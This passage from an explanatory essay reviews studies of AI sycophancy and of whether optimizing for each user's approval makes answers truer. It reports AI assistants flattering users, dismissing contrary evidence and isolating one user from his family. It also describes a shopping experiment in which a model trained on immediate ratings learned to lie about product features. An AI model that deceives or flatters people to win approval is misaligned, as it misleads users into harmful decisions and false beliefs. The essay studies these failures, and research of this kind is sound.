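Only the fourth study followed people over time. It randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also less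 satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others.

These effects are small, but the assistant in this experiment had no memory between conversations, so a product with memory might have a larger effect. Even without memory, people felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks.

Participants' certainty in their views stayed flat or fell slightly over time, and did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. A strong belief loop in ordinary users should have made the sycophantic group more certain, so this is evidence against a rapid spiral in everyday use. It doesn't rule out a slower one, because participants chose from 16 topics and didn't have to keep discussing the same belief. The study also didn't check whether their beliefs were true.

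### What other people can change

A mixed audience brings in evidence that doesn't depend on what the user wants to hear. Suppose Ana, now 88% confident, posts her claim publicly, and Ben replies with the street's sales figures. If she thinks those figures are eight times more likely if trade didn't rise than if it did, her odds fall from 7.6 to about 0.95, which returns her confidence to roughly 50%. In Chandra and colleagues' model, this could even reverse the loop, because once Ana starts to voice doubts, a sycophantic assistant will agree with those too.

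*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) similarly finds, in a different mathematical model, that strong and authentic outside evidence can reverse a false belief sustained by sycophancy. Both results are theoretical and assume that the user takes the new evidence seriously. But Ana could instead ask the assistant what is wrong with Ben's figures. In the chat logs, chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's preferred story.

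A chatbot can also separate users from people who might disagree with them. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Other people don't help if they only agree. The same paper cites research on adolescent friends who keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

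Having friends may not be enough protection either. In the three-week study, the effect on people's willingness to seek advice from AI was not significantly weaker among those with stronger social networks. This result concerns advice rather than false beliefs, but it suggests that friends can't challenge what the assistant said about a problem unless they hear about that problem.

Some users become suspicious on their own. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. In research that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed flattery trusted the chatbot less, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

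Users who leave are harder to study. In the three-week study, 15.7% of those with an assistant didn't complete every session, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid people a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about who would stop using a real product.

A user who leaves is protected from the belief loop but could make the training loop worse for everyone else. Suppose 60 out of 100 users like flattery and 40 dislike it. If half of those who dislike it leave, the company would see approval of flattering answers rise from 60% to 75% (60 of the remaining 80 users), although nobody had changed their mind.

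## When tailoring to one person makes answers truer

Optimizing for individual approval might make answers more truthful in some cases. Users who dislike flattery wouldn't need to leave if their assistant were tailored to be candid with them. Optimizing for average approval can also produce answers that don't account for what people know about their own lives.

### Some people want candor

In a fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues tested how many people would choose a flattering assistant after trying the alternatives. Each of 500 American adults described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation with each of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the person's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the person's reasoning. Participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. They then picked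 the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

If a company gave everyone the most popular version, all 500 people would get flattery, whereas 227 would avoid it if each person kept the version they chose. Individual choice does better here only because a majority chose flattery. If 45% had chosen flattery and 55% the neutral version, giving everyone the majority's choice would have flattered no one, while individual choice would still have flattered 45%. A company could also ignore the vote and give everyone the neutral version.

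The researchers' three-week trial suggests that people don't quickly tire of agreement, even after more than three turns. Across 12 conversations, people with the sycophantic assistant consistently found it more helpful than others found the neutral or challenging one, and they were more inclined to act on its advice. But each person used only one version, so they couldn't compare versions. Nobody has tested whether people who choose a challenging assistant remain happy with it.

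Someone who chooses the challenging assistant might still give it a thumbs-down later for criticizing their plan. If the assistant keeps learning from that person's ratings, it could gradually lose the candor they asked for. A fixed setting would avoid this, but it wouldn't help the majority who chose flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough.

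### What only the user knows

Suppose a doctor sees that a patient's diabetes is out of control and raises the insulin dose. The patient hasn't been taking the insulin because it costs too much, so the higher dose won't help. Another doctor who read the medical record would probably approve, because the cost isn't in the record.

*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) studied such errors in 4,496 visits that patients recorded at US Veterans Affairs clinics. Clinicians asked about only 55% of the clues that something in a patient's life was interfering with their care. Among cases with a known outcome, the problem had improved four to six months later in 73% of those where the care plan addressed the patient's circumstances, compared with 46% of those where it didn't. The researchers didn't randomly assign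 patients to the two kinds of plan, so some of the gap may reflect easier problems or better clinicians.

People who judge AI advice can have the same blind spot. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to common questions about health and money, and had another language model rate their safety from 1 to 7. Given no information about the user, this judge rated the answers about 5 ("safe"). When the prompt described the user as highly vulnerable, for instance because of debt, illness and isolation, it rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

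The researchers then included up to five facts about the user in the question. They tried the facts people said they would be most likely to mention and the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, but neither set closed the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because they didn't check the AI judge's scores against human experts.

Both studies show that information about a person is valuable, but neither shows that the person's approval is a good way to get it. Suppose 100 people show an assistant the same café plan, and it warns each of them that the rent is too high. Ten of them pay half the usual rent, which the plan doesn't mention. The warning is wrong for them, and all ten give it a thumbs-down. It is right for the other 90, but 27 of them also give it a thumbs-down because they dislike the news.

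Strangers rating these answers would approve of all 100 warnings, including the 10 that are wrong. The users' clicks do reflect those mistakes, but only 10 of the 37 thumbs-down (27%) come from people who got a wrong warning. A model trained on the clicks would mostly learn that people dislike warnings. Asking each user what they pay in rent would work better, because the model could then tell whether the warning applies.

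### Correcting a person's actual reasons

People can hold the same false belief for different reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave needs to know that a horizontal rod held it out. That fact won't help someone who doubts the landings for another reason.

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI model argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed, addressing the reasons each person gave. More than 2,000 people took part, and three rounds of conversation reduced their belief by about 20% on average (recounted in Corbett and Tangen, 2025, *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*). The effect was still there two months later.

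*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows five of the eight versions in the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
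| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the original, though the experiment could detect only large differences. The AI in that version still acknowledged people's feelings and told them stories, so personal attention alone achieved little. In a second experiment with 903 participants and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject.

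These experiments can't show how much tailoring contributed, because none of them gave people a general correction for comparison. Corbett and Tangen came closer in a study of 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed the myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given their reasons for believing it. Others read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the same myth, and a third group chatted with the AI about something else.

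Compared with the unrelated chat, the tailored conversation lowered belief by 36.6 points and the general corrective passage lowered it by 26.8, about 73% as much. The difference between the tailored conversation and the passage was 9.8 points at first, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months. The two-month difference was no longer statistically reliable, though it could still be real.

Even this may overstate the benefit of tailoring, because one group had a conversation while the other only read, and the passages addressed the myths indirectly. A cleaner test would give some people a message written for them and others a message written for someone who held the same belief for different reasons.

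The evidence on vaccines is similar. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* describes a randomized trial in which a chatbot increased people's intention to get the HPV vaccine in the short term but had no lasting advantage over ordinary public health materials.

Correction didn't seem to put people off. Corbett and Tangen's participants rated the corrective conversation 84.9 out of 100 for engagement, compared with 81.5 for the unrelated chat and 75.4 for the passage. If people find a well-aimed correction about as engaging as an unrelated chat, a truthful assistant may lose less approval than is assumed in the argument against optimizing for individual approval. But the study corrected myths about the brain, which are easier to give up than a personal plan such as opening a café.

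The strongest objection to all this evidence is that the researchers, not the users, decided what the AI would argue for. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories instead, and belief rose by about 13 points. When another AI then rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

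Tailoring can therefore make either a falsehood or a correction more persuasive, and an assistant trained only on a user's approval is not trained to take the accurate side. Users also can't count on becoming better judges of accuracy. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced false beliefs but built no lasting skill at spotting misinformation.

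### When the majority is wrong

Barreto and colleagues argue for individual reward models because the most popular answer can disappoint many users. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, while the other 40% prefer it only two times out of ten. Always choosing A pleases users 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. Choosing A for the larger group and B for the smaller one pleases them 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of the time. Barreto and colleagues also show that this advantage disappears if everyone has the same preferences. A model that distinguishes between users may then need more training data without pleasing them more often.

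This calculation counts approval, but it also applies to truthfulness if one answer is true and the other false. Optimizing for average approval then favors the false answer if most people prefer it. Corbett and Tangen cite research in which more than 90% of teachers believed that students learn best when lessons match their "learning style", an idea that studies don't support. If teachers rated answers according to this belief, a model trained on their average ratings would give everyone the false answer. A model tailored to each teacher's approval would at least give the true answer to the few who doubted the idea.

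On questions where the majority is right, however, tailoring answers to each person gives the minority false answers. Suppose the majority is right on 80% of questions and includes 70% of people on each one. Answers that follow the majority are then true 80% of the time, while answers that follow each individual are true 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. If majorities are equally large whether they are right or wrong, following individuals produces more true answers than following the majority only when the majority is wrong on more than half of the questions.

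Even then, only people who already preferred the truth gain. Under either system, the teachers who believe in learning styles hear that they are right. To correct them, a developer would have to give raters who know the research more weight than the others.

### Approval after the outcome

People who rate an answer immediately have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the answer can make their guess too optimistic. The café owner would be less likely to approve of flattery if he rated it after two years in business.

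In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to get such ratings without waiting. They trained small language models as shopping assistants, with another language model playing the customer. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then decided whether to buy and compared the service from different assistants. In one version of the training, the customer compared them right after the conversation, while in the other it first learned whether the product met its needs.

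The model trained on immediate ratings learned to deceive customers. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. The model trained on delayed ratings said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met a set requirement. The value of the outcome was −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

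| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the deceptive assistant about as highly as the honest one, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest one. Training on delayed ratings also helped slightly outside shopping. It reduced the model's score on a separate sycophancy test from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised the score to 70.0%.

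This improvement came from the timing of the ratings, since neither model learned from one particular user's approval. But outside a simulation, the person who received the advice is often the only one who finds out how it turned out. For example, the café owner will know whether the café made money, which a stranger judging the answer today can't know. Individual approval is therefore most likely to be a good guide to truthfulness when the person gives it after seeing the outcome.

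That works only if the outcome exposes the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave Claude conversations a thumbs-up far less often than average when they had acted on the AI's advice or messages in ways they seemed to regret, but more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs. Some users had ended relationships or moved home because of such beliefs, and most still held them. The researchers could see regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later.

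Some advice also prevents the outcome that would test it. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing had no new information when they gave their second rating. If an assistant talks a man out of opening a café, he will never know whether it would have succeeded. Ana may never face consequences for believing that the cycle lane raised trade, so she could still approve of the assistant's flattery a year later.
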